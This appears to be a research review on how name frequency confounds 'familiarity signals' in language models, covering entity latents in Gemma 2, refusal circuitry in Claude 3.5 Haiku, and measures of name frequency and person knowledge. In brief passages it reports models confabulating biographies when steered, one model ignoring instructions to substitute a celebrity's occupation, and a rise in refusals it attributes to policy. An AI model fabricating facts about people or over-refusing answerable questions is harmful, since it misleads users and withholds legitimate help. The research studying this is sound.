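# Name frequency and knowledge of the person in language models' familiarity signals

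## What a familiarity signal is and why name frequency confuses it

A familiarity signal is a quantity that researchers can read from a language model's internal numbers and that differs between names of people the model knows and names of people it does not. Here, a model "knows" a person if, given the name, it can produce correct facts about that particular person. Two research groups described such signals in 2024 and 2025, and both linked them to whether a model answers a question about a person or replies that it has no information.

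Famous people's names also appear in writing far more often than other people's. So a quantity that seems to measure what the model knows about people could partly or entirely measure how often their names appeared in its training text.

### Reading a name inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common surname is usually a single token, while an unusual one is usually split into several. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. Part of each layer, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the rest of the layer updates each token's list separately. All these internal numbers are called activations.

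A linear probe is about the simplest way to extract a property from a model's hidden states. Researchers collect hidden states labeled by whether the name is known or unknown, fit one weight to each number in the hidden state, and use the weighted sum as a score. They usually grade this score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for example, linear probes for detecting made-up entities in long answers had AUROCs above 0.85. An AUROC depends on which two classes are compared, so the same probe can have an excellent AUROC when the unknown names are gibberish and a mediocre one when they belong to real but obscure people.

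A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions picked from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

The $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions, $b$ is a constant, and $a_j(x)$ is the amount of direction $j$ present in this hidden state. Training penalises both the error of the sum and the number of non-zero amounts, so most of the $a_j$ are zero on any given token. Each unit $j$ is called a latent. Many latents have a recognisable meaning, although nobody specified it in advance.

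Researchers usually take these readings at the last token of the name. One reason is that the model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Michael" cannot reflect the "Jordan" that follows. Another is the finding that attention in the early layers gathers the parts of a name into its last token, and attention in later layers retrieves facts about the entity from there. But that position also holds the surname token, along with whatever the model has stored about how common the surname is.

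### The known-entity and unknown-entity latents in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, were the first to report such latents. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They wrote fill-in prompts from the facts listed there and had two of Google's Gemma 2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) complete them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

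They conceded that the rule is rough, since a model can guess an attribute correctly or happen to miss the ones it was asked for. The rule is also stricter for players than for films, because players had only three attributes (birthplace, birth date and teams), while films had six, including genre, which a title can give away.

The next step was to find latents that respond to one group and not the other. For each latent $j$, Ferrando and colleagues computed a separation score,

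$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group on which the latent is active at all. A latent active on 80 of 100 known names and 10 of 100 unknown ones would score 0.7. Unknown-entity latents get the same score with the sign reversed. In Gemma 2 2B the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, used a different decomposition tool on the same model and found shared entity features spread over layers 4 to 10, most densely at layer 10, which is close enough.

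Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that worked for entities in general. They dropped latents that were active on more than 2% of random text, then ranked the rest, across all layers, by their worst score on the four entity types. The two top-ranked latents are at layers 13 and 15, a little past the peak. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-tested both on 800 entities not used in the selection and measured AUROCs of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. An AUROC of 0.874 means that if one known and one unknown entity are picked at random, the known-entity latent scores the known one higher about seven times out of eight.

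The researchers then tested steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden state while the model runs. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. With no intervention, the model declined to answer some of them. When they added the unknown-entity direction, it declined nearly all. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly from the no-intervention baseline, and editing the model's weights so that nothing could write along the unknown-entity direction reduced them much more. For comparison, the researchers also steered with ten random latents.

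In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. With the known-entity latent turned up, the model invented an answer.

The additions were large, around twice the length of the hidden state. Che and Li found almost no change in refusals when they kept the unknown-entity latent within the range it takes on ordinary inputs. Steering therefore shows that pushing on the direction can change what the model does, but not how much the model relies on that direction in normal use.

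### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The second signal comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small production model. The study used a tool that replaces part of the model with 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive, much like latents. The tool then traces how these features drive one another on a single prompt.

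"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests a model by asking which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model does not know. When the model ran as a plain text predictor, with no chat format, it continued the sentence with "pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Tracing linked the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are activated by features that respond to the chat format in general. On this account, the assistant declines by default, whatever the question. Unfamiliar-name features also activate the "can't answer" group. They take their input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a generic feature for first names, which suggests that they too are active for any name unless something suppresses them.

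For the Michael Jordan question, features specific to Jordan activate known-entity and known-answer features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to answer "basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the features' activity. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words like "Hypothetical".

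Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be large compared with the features' ordinary values. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes.

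In one of those cases, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them enough. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says this kind of error can occur when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

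That goes somewhat beyond what the example shows. Lindsey and colleagues themselves attribute the wrong answer to the model's knowledge that Karpathy works on deep learning. The example shows that the signal can be on when the model lacks the particular fact. It doesn't show whether the signal was responding to some knowledge of Karpathy or to a string that had appeared many times in the model's training data.

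### Where frequency comes in

When a person becomes famous, people write more about them, and the sentences that give facts about them also repeat their name. Training on this text therefore gives a model both more knowledge of the person and more exposure to their name.

*Do I Know This Entity?* labels entities as known or unknown by whether the model answers questions about them correctly. This is a sensible measure of knowledge, but it doesn't control for name frequency, which almost certainly differs between the two groups. Suppose a latent in Gemma only registered how often a name had occurred in the training data. It would be active on most of the known group and few of the unknown group, and so would get a high separation score. Requiring the latent to work on players, films, cities and songs alike wouldn't rule it out, because the names of much-discussed films and cities also occur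 often.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after August 2024, beyond the models' training data. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent was active on 6% of the titles and the unknown-entity latent on 53%. Both explanations predict this result, because a title absent from the training data is both unknown and infrequent.

Separating the two properties requires names that are high on one and low on the other. The grid below sorts names by how many people share them and by whether the model has information about anyone with that name. The placements are based on everyday experience with English names, not on corpus counts, and the name in the last cell is invented.

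| | Famous bearer | No bearer the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Common name** | Will Smith | Wilson Brown |
| **Rare name** | Arnold Schwarzenegger | Edric Vantorrel |

A signal that depended on knowledge of the person would be high in the left column and low in the right, while one that depended on how ordinary the name is would be high in the top row and low in the bottom. Both signals would be high for Will Smith and low for Edric Vantorrel, so testing more names like those can't distinguish them. Names like Wilson Brown and Arnold Schwarzenegger can, because the two signals would differ on them.

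Most datasets include only the two uninformative cases, famous people whose names appear throughout the training text and obscure or invented people whose names hardly appear in it. Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, for example, share a first name, but "Jordan" is a far more common surname than "Batkin". Invented names are also often odd-looking strings. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish models, found that activations partly separated fabricated names from real names the model did not know, which would not happen if the activations reflected only familiarity with the entity. The published examples for Gemma do include one Wilson Brown, on whose name the unknown-entity latent is active, but a single name is limited evidence.

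"Rare" in the grid means that few people have the name. Schwarzenegger's name is rare in this sense, but his full name appears in text very often because of him. A researcher would have trouble finding a famous person whose name seldom appears in text.

Ferrando and colleagues tested a closely related explanation, that the latents might only register how predictable a token is from the words before it, since the end of a famous name is easy to predict. They measured the correlation between activation and token probability in Gemma 2 2B over a large sample of web text, and found 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent. They called these correlations negligible and rejected the explanation.

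The known-entity latent's small correlation with token probability may understate the relationship, because the latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything that varies across all text. If the latent is treated as either on or off, the correlation equals the gap in average token probability between "on" and "off" tokens, in standard deviations, multiplied by $\sqrt{0.006 \times 0.994} \approx 0.077$. A coefficient of 0.067 then corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma but less than 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence is mixed. For the unknown-entity latents, the coefficients don't support such a relationship in any of the three models.

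In any case predictability and frequency are different things. "Brown" is hard to predict after "Wilson" however often each of them occurs.

Che and Li found direct evidence that wording affects the known-entity latent even when the entity stays the same. They compared questions that used an entity's usual name with questions that used a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for one video game. The usual names raised the latent's activation and also raised answer accuracy, by 11.2 percentage points over 500 pairs, so familiarity of wording and usable knowledge moved together here too. Still, a latent that depended only on the entity would not have changed.

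If known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress a default refusal, and ordinary first names and surnames are enough to activate them, then the model would make up a biography when asked about an unknown Wilson Brown. It would also decline questions about people with unusual names, even when it could have answered them. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that models may have a kind of self-knowledge, an internal representation of what they can and cannot recall, but that claim would be in doubt if the features only track how often strings appear.

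People who share a name with a celebrity face a related problem. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) studied models' behaviour in such cases, but not their activations. They gave three commercial models short texts about an ordinary person with a famous name. The texts omitted the person's occupation, age and country, and the instructions were to label only what the text supported. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for a synthetic name in the same text, and only for celebrities it recognised. None of the three models made the substitution when the text stated facts that contradicted the celebrity's.

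## The different frequencies a name can have

Will Smith is a frequent name in several senses. "Will" is an everyday verb as well as a first name, "Smith" is one of the most common English surnames, many people have the full name, and newspapers often mention one of them. Other names are frequent in some of these senses but not others, and a familiarity signal could depend on any of them. "Name frequency" can mean at least five quantities: token frequency, component frequency, full-string frequency, name commonness, and the association between first name and surname.

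### Tokens, components and full names

Token frequency is how often a single token occurs in the training text, in any use. The count for the token "Will" includes its use as a verb, in questions like "Will it rain?", as well as its use as a name.

Many names have no token of their own. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of Emily, which a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) may keep whole, and Emilee, which it may cut into "Emi" and "lee". Because "lee" also appears in many other words, its count is a poor measure of how often Emilee occurs.

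Of 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register, 23,095 were a single token in at least one of 12 tokenizers, but only 4,052 were in all 12. DeepSeek's vocabulary includes 4,998 of the names as single tokens, and Aya's includes 20,020. A researcher who wants to match names by token frequency therefore has to redo the matching for each model.

In Nayeem and Rafiei's statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in the log of a name's count multiplied its odds of being a single token by 2.94, and an increase of one standard deviation in its length roughly halved them. At equal count and length, the odds were 3.36 times as high for names typical of men as for names typical of women, and 0.42 times as high for names typical of Black Americans as for names typical of white Americans. This matters for familiarity signals because a list of celebrities and a list of unknown people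 can easily differ in gender and ethnicity, and their names would then probably be split into tokens differently too.

Component frequency is how often the first name and the surname each occur as words, regardless of how the tokenizer splits them. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 American first names occur in several collections of training text. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the median count was 163,014 for white men's names and 13,149 for Hispanic women's names.

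Full-string frequency is how often the complete name occurs, whoever it refers to. It can't exceed the frequency of the name's rarer component, and it can be far lower because two very common components may rarely occur together.

Name commonness is the number of people who have a name, so it doesn't depend on any text. Researchers take it from official lists. For instance, Wolfe and Caliskan combined Social Security records of births in 1990 with a list of first names from mortgage data. The list's compiler estimated that it covered 85.6% of the US population. Such lists usually give first names and surnames separately. Researchers can estimate how many people have a full name by multiplying the share with the first name by the share with the surname, but this assumes that first names are independent of surnames. José Nowak would then be as common as José García if the surnames were equally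 common. A register of full names, such as a voter roll, avoids this assumption.

### How strongly a first name and a surname go together

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{first}, \text{last})}{p(\text{first})\; p(\text{last})}$$

Here $p(\text{first}, \text{last})$ is the share of all name mentions that combine this first name and this surname, and $p(\text{first})$ and $p(\text{last})$ are the shares that contain each part. If the parts were independent, the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0 bits. Each additional bit means the pairing is twice as frequent relative to what independence would predict.

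Suppose a corpus has 1 billion name mentions, and a first name occurs in 1 million of them and a surname in 100,000. The shares are 0.001 and 0.0001, so if the two names were independent, they would occur together in one mention out of 10 million, or 100 times in the corpus. If they actually occur together 6,400 times, that is 64 times as often as expected, and the PMI is 6 bits.

The PMI contains no information beyond the counts used to compute it. The full-string frequency equals the chance count multiplied by $2^{\text{PMI}}$ (here $100 \times 64$), so names with equal component frequencies but different full-string frequencies also have different PMIs.

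A name can have a high PMI even if the person isn't famous. Suppose a surname occurs 10 times in the same corpus, always after a first name that occurs 1,000 times. The expected number of co-occurrences by chance is 0.00001, so the PMI is almost 20 bits, yet the person may be someone who signed ten forum posts. PMI is also higher when the first name and surname share a cultural background. "García" presumably follows "José" more often than chance predicts, whether or not the person is famous.

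The same counts give the probability that the surname follows the first name. In the worked example this is 6,400 out of 1 million, or 0.64%, compared with 0.01% for the surname overall. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so they should learn this probability fairly directly, and an early test suggests that they do. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave several models a first name and recorded the text they generated next. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages, produced the right surname for 50.7% of people prominent in US news. An older GPT model trained on fiction did so for none of them.

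The results for individual people depend on more than how often the news mentions them:

| Person | Media mentions | Census rank of first name (1990) | Probability GPT-2 gave the surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 373,952 | 788 | 80.9% |
| Robert Mueller | 322,466 | 3 | 2.1% at most |
| Bernie Sanders | 97,104 | 757 | 66.8% |
| Marco Rubio | 56,224 | 363 | 15.2% |
| Richard Nixon | 55,911 | 7 | 2.1% at most |

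Clinton and Mueller had similar numbers of mentions, as did Rubio and Nixon. But Robert and Richard are very common first names, so a mention of some Robert is rarely a mention of Mueller. Donald is common as well, and GPT-2 still gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%, presumably because his 2.8 million mentions outweighed the other Donalds. (The media counts are not counts from GPT-2's own training text, so the comparison is approximate.)

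Context can change the probabilities greatly. When the text before "Robert" mentioned a CNN report, the probability of "Mueller" rose to 82.2%. After "my best friend, Hillary", "Clinton" still had a probability of 46.5%, although very few people are best friends with Hillary Clinton. PMI is a single number for the whole corpus, so it can't capture such differences.

### One bearer or many

Two names can match on all the text counts above and still differ in whom the mentions are about. If a share $q_i$ of a name's mentions refers to bearer $i$, the entropy of the mentions is

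$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

If all 1,000 mentions of a name refer to one person, that person's share is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If the mentions are spread evenly over 100 people, each person's share is 0.01 and the entropy is $\log_2 100$, about 6.6 bits.

This difference matters most for separating frequency from knowledge. A model trained on the first name had up to a thousand sentences from which to learn about one person. For the second name, it had ten sentences about each of a hundred people and no easy way to match each sentence to the right person. A signal that depended only on the full string would be the same for both names, but one that depended on knowledge of the person would probably differ.

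Real names often fall in between. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 mentions refer to a celebrity and the other 100 refer to 100 different people, once each. The name now has 101 bearers, more than the evenly shared one, but the entropy is only 1.1 bits. Since $2^{1.1}$ is a little over 2, the mentions are about as mixed as if two people had split them equally. Name commonness would be misleading here, because nearly all the people who share the name appear in the text rarely or never.

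Entropy is also the hardest of these quantities to measure, because it requires deciding which person each mention refers to. A researcher can sample a few hundred mentions of a single name and label them by hand. Doing this for thousands of names would require an entity-linking program, which assigns each mention to an entry in a database such as Wikidata and makes errors, particularly about people who have no entry.

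### Counting names in training text

Google and Anthropic haven't released the training text of Gemma 2 or Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models in which researchers first described familiarity signals, so outsiders can only use other text to estimate how often a name appears in it. They can count names exactly for models with open training data, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Reading trillions of tokens for every name would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. Infini-gram (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All the places where "Michael Jordan" begins are therefore next to each other, and the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds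 on average, however long or frequent the string is. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens.

Infini-gram searches for tokens, so it can miss a name where the tokenizer split it differently, for example after an opening quotation mark. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes the raw bytes of the text instead. Its compressed index is 44% of the size of the corpus, while infini-gram's is several times the size of the text. Infini-gram mini covers 46 terabytes, including web pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected in early 2025. Searching is slower than with infini-gram, but short strings still take less than half a second.

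For a long list of names, another option is the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which combines the names into one search pattern and checks for all of them in a single pass through the corpus. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, used it to look for people whom OLMo-2 would hardly know. They took up to 10,000 names of people from a collection of mostly unpublished Black writing, kept the infrequent ones that appeared in at least three documents, and searched for them in all of OLMo-2's training data. They counted names with fewer than 100 matches as unseen. This left 322 names, which manual checks reduced to 156.

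A byte or character search counts strings inside longer words, so "Ann" also matches "Annex". Searching for "Ann" with a space on each side would exclude "Annex", but it would also miss "Ann" before a comma. Sui and colleagues saved the text around matches for the low-count names and checked a sample by hand. Some single names are also names of other things. Shwartz and colleagues suspected this was why GPT-2 wrote unusually distinctive text about Virginia, which is also a US state, and Irma, which is also a hurricane.

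Full names have fewer accidental matches, but an exact search misses mentions that use another form of the name. Shwartz and colleagues point out that text may refer to Hillary Clinton as "Hillary Rodham Clinton", "H.R.C." or just "Hillary", none of which contains the string "Hillary Clinton". The undercount is probably worst for people who go by a nickname or a single name.

Exact search also counts namesakes together. A count for "Wilson Brown" includes every Wilson Brown in the corpus, and may include no mentions of the person a researcher has in mind. With Sui and colleagues' threshold of 100 matches, an obscure person with a common name could count as seen because of other people, and so be left off the list of unseen names. Such a list therefore tends to favour unusual names, which makes it harder to compare name frequency with knowledge of the person.

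Nicknames are easier to deal with. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) took alternative names from Wikidata and had GPT-4.1 remove the ones that commonly mean something else, such as "us" for the United States. They then added mentions of the remaining aliases to each entity's count. They filtered only the aliases, so the count for a person with a common main name still included mentions of other people.

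### Traces of frequency inside models

Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether a model's hidden states reflect a first name's frequency even when the name refers to no particular person. They collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name "Taylor", excluding those about public figures such as Taylor Swift. They then replaced "Taylor" with each of their 3,757 first names, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became, for example, "I saw Latisha last week". In four models, including GPT-2 and Google's BERT, they measured how similar each name's hidden states were across sentences.

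Hidden states for rare names changed less from sentence to sentence, which means these names had higher self-similarity. The rank correlation between frequency and self-similarity (from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones) ranged from −0.523 to −0.763, depending on the model and layer. Frequency may not be the direct cause of this strong relationship, because frequent names were also much more likely to be single tokens, with rank correlations of 0.630 to 0.835, and names split into several tokens had higher self-similarity. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) describes the same overlap between frequency and tokenization in a separate set of 608 names. Most single-token names had higher average frequencies, and names split into several tokens had similarly low ones.

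An erratum has overturned Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that hidden states for rare names moved further from the model's initial vectors for them, which they had taken as evidence that models overfit rare names. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reports that a bug had transposed the matrices and that the corrected code shows no significant correlation between frequency and this measure. The erratum doesn't affect their self-similarity result.

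*Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) compared different names rather than the same name across sentences. In the last layer of a fine-tuned GPT-2, the embeddings of the least frequent first names were less similar to one another than those of the most frequent ones. This preliminary analysis, too, suggests that a probe could partly separate rare first names from common ones without any knowledge of a person.

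Language models process single-token and multi-token names differently even when the names have similar frequencies. Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of first names, each with one single-token name and one that the tokenizers split into two or three tokens, and matched the names in each pair on frequency, length, gender and ethnicity. They gave three recent models prompts about, for instance, a fellowship application, and measured the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "promising" at an intermediate layer. These probabilities differed systematically between single-token and multi-token names in all eight demographic groups. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that tokenization is the cause, since they couldn't observe how often each name had occurred in the models' training text.

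All of this concerns first names. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked at whole facts, such as that Miles Davis plays the trumpet. In some cases a simple linear formula can stand in for the model's retrieval of a fact:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state at the subject (Miles Davis), $o$ is the final hidden state that produces the answer (trumpet), and $W$ and $b$ are fixed for the relation "plays the instrument". Merullo and colleagues fitted $W$ and $b$ on eight examples per relation. They used the formula to edit a subject's hidden state so that the model would give a different answer, such as guitar for Davis. Their main score is the share of these edits that work.

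They compared the scores with counts from the training data of two OLMo models, at eight points during training. The score for a relation correlated at 0.82 with how often its subjects and answers occurred in the same stretch of training text. It correlated less with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) occurred at all. In OLMo-7B, the edits worked more than 90% of the time once subject and answer had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, whether the model reached that number early or late in training. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000.

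The best predictor was how often the name appeared together with the fact, rather than any of the five name frequencies. That count is closer to what a model would need to learn the fact. However, the correlations are across relations, with counts averaged over all the people or places in each, so they don't show that a well-covered musician has a cleaner representation than an obscure one within the same relation.

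Merullo and colleagues also used how well the linear formula worked to estimate how often a term occurred in the training text. For terms that were answers to factual questions, the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. When they applied the method to GPT-J, a different model with different training data, the figure was 65%, compared with 42% for estimates based only on the model's accuracy and answer probabilities.

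Some of the answers were people, such as Will Smith's mother, Caroline Bright, for whom the estimate was 59 occurrences and the true count was 48. For Princess Diana, the true count was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. A model's internal state does carry information about frequency, but the estimates are rough and depend on which fact the researcher uses.

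Mozafari and colleagues asked instead whether a model's answers reflect frequency. They counted the names and aliases of 2,000 entities, 400 of them people, in the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training data. They then had two OLMo models judge which entity was more popular in every pair of the same type. For people, the larger model's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.837 with the counts. Wikipedia pageviews, a common measure of fame, had 0.820.

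The sampling inflates these figures. From 5,000 people, the researchers took the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. If two equal groups don't overlap on either measure, the rank correlation is 0.75 even when the order within each group is random. The model's ranking correlated with the counts at 0.602 within the high-count group but only 0.137 within the low-count group. For pageviews, the correlations were 0.557 and 0.003, respectively.

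Mozafari and colleagues conclude that models' popularity judgments follow training frequency more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. But they report correlations only with training frequency, so none directly compares the judgments with Wikipedia popularity. The larger model's pairwise judgments correlate with training frequency slightly better than pageviews do, and for obscure people neither correlates well. Namesakes may explain some of this weak correlation, since a few mentions of other people can change the order of names with low counts.

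Frequency in text is also an imperfect guide to what people recognise. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how much text in Wikipedia and other corpora was about each possible answer to exam questions, and found that this did not consistently match how recognisable the terms were to the public. They cite earlier work which found that frequent words are familiar but that familiar words are not always frequent. One reason may be that writers leave out what everybody knows. Text mentions green bananas more often than yellow ones, for example. This applies only partly to names, because a writer discussing Will Smith has to name him somehow, however well known he is.

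## What counts as knowing the person

A model's knowledge of a person is no easier to measure than the frequency of a name, because researchers have to decide how many correct facts the model must produce, which facts count and who checks them. They have used four main criteria: correct answers to set questions, specific facts in an open-ended answer, public measures of fame, and counts of training documents about the person.

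Meeting these criteria correlates with name frequency for two reasons. First, a model can sometimes meet a criterion without knowing anything about the person, for instance by guessing from the name. Stricter marking can prevent this. Second, even a perfect criterion would correlate with frequency, because the text that gives facts about people also names them. The choice of people to test therefore also matters.

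### Correct answers to set questions

The simplest test is to ask the model a few questions about the person. Ferrando and colleagues did this with Gemma 2, labelling an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got none right.

A model can guess some quiz answers from a name. If it has never encountered a particular Giovanni Rossi, it can still guess that he was born in Italy, and will often be right. Suppose a model knows nothing about a group of basketball players, but guesses the birthplace correctly 20% of the time, the team 10% and the birth date 1%. (These rates are made up.) It would get two or more answers right for only about 2% of the players, so few would wrongly count as known. The larger effect is on the unknown group. The chance of getting all three wrong is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 71%, so the rule would discard more than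 a quarter of the players for one lucky answer. Many of those players would have names that reveal where they come from. The names left in the unknown group would then differ in type from the known ones, and a probe could learn that difference instead of whether the model knows the person.

The result also depends on which facts the quiz asks for. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity to 201 models, mainly to estimate the models' size from how much they know. He took 557 of the questions from Wikidata, and these concern institutions, places and works rather than people. Some of them ask for an entity's name and others for a year, such as when a bridge opened. Li grouped the entities by sitelinks, the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on them:

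| Sitelinks | Entities | Correct on names | Correct on years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.0 points |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% | 8.1 points |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% | 25.5 points |

Li's explanation is that text about a famous bridge repeats its name thousands of times, but only a small fraction of those mentions give the opening year. The 25-point gap is uncertain because the top group is small. If the same pattern holds for people, a quiz on birth dates will label some frequently mentioned people as unknown.

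Older results also show that models can lack facts about popular entities. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered only 48% of general questions about the most popular entities, and its accuracy was lower for less popular ones. It correctly answered only 16% of questions about the most popular academics.

A model may also have the facts to answer a question but refuse to answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On one of the harder sets, the refusal rate rose from 15% to 85%. Li thinks most of the drop in score reflects a change in refusal policy, though he can't show that the newer model still has the facts.

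Refusals are a particular problem for research on familiarity signals. A signal may make a chat model decline questions about unfamiliar names. If the researcher then counts each refusal as not knowing the person, the signal has partly produced the labels used to test it. Fill-in prompts like those of Ferrando and colleagues largely avoid this problem.

### NameRank's open question

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) replaces the quiz with a single open question. The question begins "Tell me what you know about [name], who [context]" and tells the model to answer "unknown" if it doesn't recognise the name. A model can therefore get credit for knowing where someone works even if it doesn't know when they were born. The paper's score, NameRank, covers 36 models and 4,685 people and things.

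The context is a short clause giving the person's role, affiliation and field, such as "Wei Zhang, a professor of mathematics at MIT who works on partial differential equations". The clause identifies which Wei Zhang the question is about, but it never includes papers, dates or specific achievements.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then judges the answer against a reference text about the person. An answer passes if it contains at least one specific fact that is true of this person and not of a namesake, that the model couldn't have guessed, and that the clause didn't supply. Nationality doesn't count, and neither does an employer that one could infer from the name, so the lucky guess about Giovanni Rossi would fail. The judge may use its own knowledge to reject a claim, but it may credit only claims it can verify. For contest medallists, fellowship holders and authors of minor papers,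 it accepts only facts in the reference text or major, well-documented achievements.

A person's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that pass. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, scores 1.00. Computer science faculty average 0.55, a broader sample of working researchers averages 0.40, and International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists average 0.12, or about four of the 36 models.

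Li and Shi also asked about invented people, using the same kind of clause and reference text. The scores were between 0.00 and 0.02, depending on the profession. The sample was small, with 41 invented people and products in all, but it indicates that fluent, made-up answers score close to zero. However, the researchers chose names that no web search could find, and such names are almost certainly rare. The result is therefore weak evidence about common names whose bearers the model doesn't know.

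The scores depend on which model judges the answers. When Li and Shi had GPT-5.1 re-judge a sample, it passed 42% of the answers, while Gemini passed 57%. The ranking of the groups stayed the same, so comparisons between groups are fairly safe, but labels for individuals are unreliable. Among ordinary researchers, the pass rate fell from 42% with Gemini to 18% with GPT-5.1, so more than half of their "known" labels would disappear with a change of judge.

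There are other reasons to be cautious about using NameRank to label names for a probe. The judge can verify more facts about famous people from its own memory, while for obscure people it has little beyond the reference text, so the criterion is probably a little more lenient for people whose names appear often. NameRank also averages over many models, but a familiarity signal belongs to one model, so a researcher would need the verdicts for that model alone. Finally, the models are given the clause as well as the name. A model might recall the right Wei Zhang when told that he teaches at MIT, but retrieve nothing about him from the name alone.

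Asking a model whom it knows would take less work, but Li and Shi conclude that models report how famous someone is in general, not what they themselves know. The researchers showed three models pairs of entities and asked which entity in each pair the model knew more about. The three rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of about 0.90. But among the entities a model did know, its ranking had almost no correlation with how well its own earlier answers had scored.

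That conclusion is probably too strong. The answer scores depended partly on how detailed each reference text was, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are a poor measure of how much a model knows. The researchers also looked at 109 pairs of people in which the model knew only the less famous person. The models claimed to know the more famous person better in at most 9% of these pairs, and often declined to choose.

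Both papers are preprints, and according to their acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the text under the authors' direction. Outside readers found that the scoring in an earlier version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* didn't match its description, and Li revised the scoring in response.

### Public measures of fame

Researchers who can't test a model on thousands of people often use fame as a proxy for how well it knows them. They assume that models know famous people better, which is true on average. Li cites *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), by Mallen, Asai and colleagues, for the finding that models are unreliable on questions about less popular facts, including questions they could answer correctly when given retrieved text.

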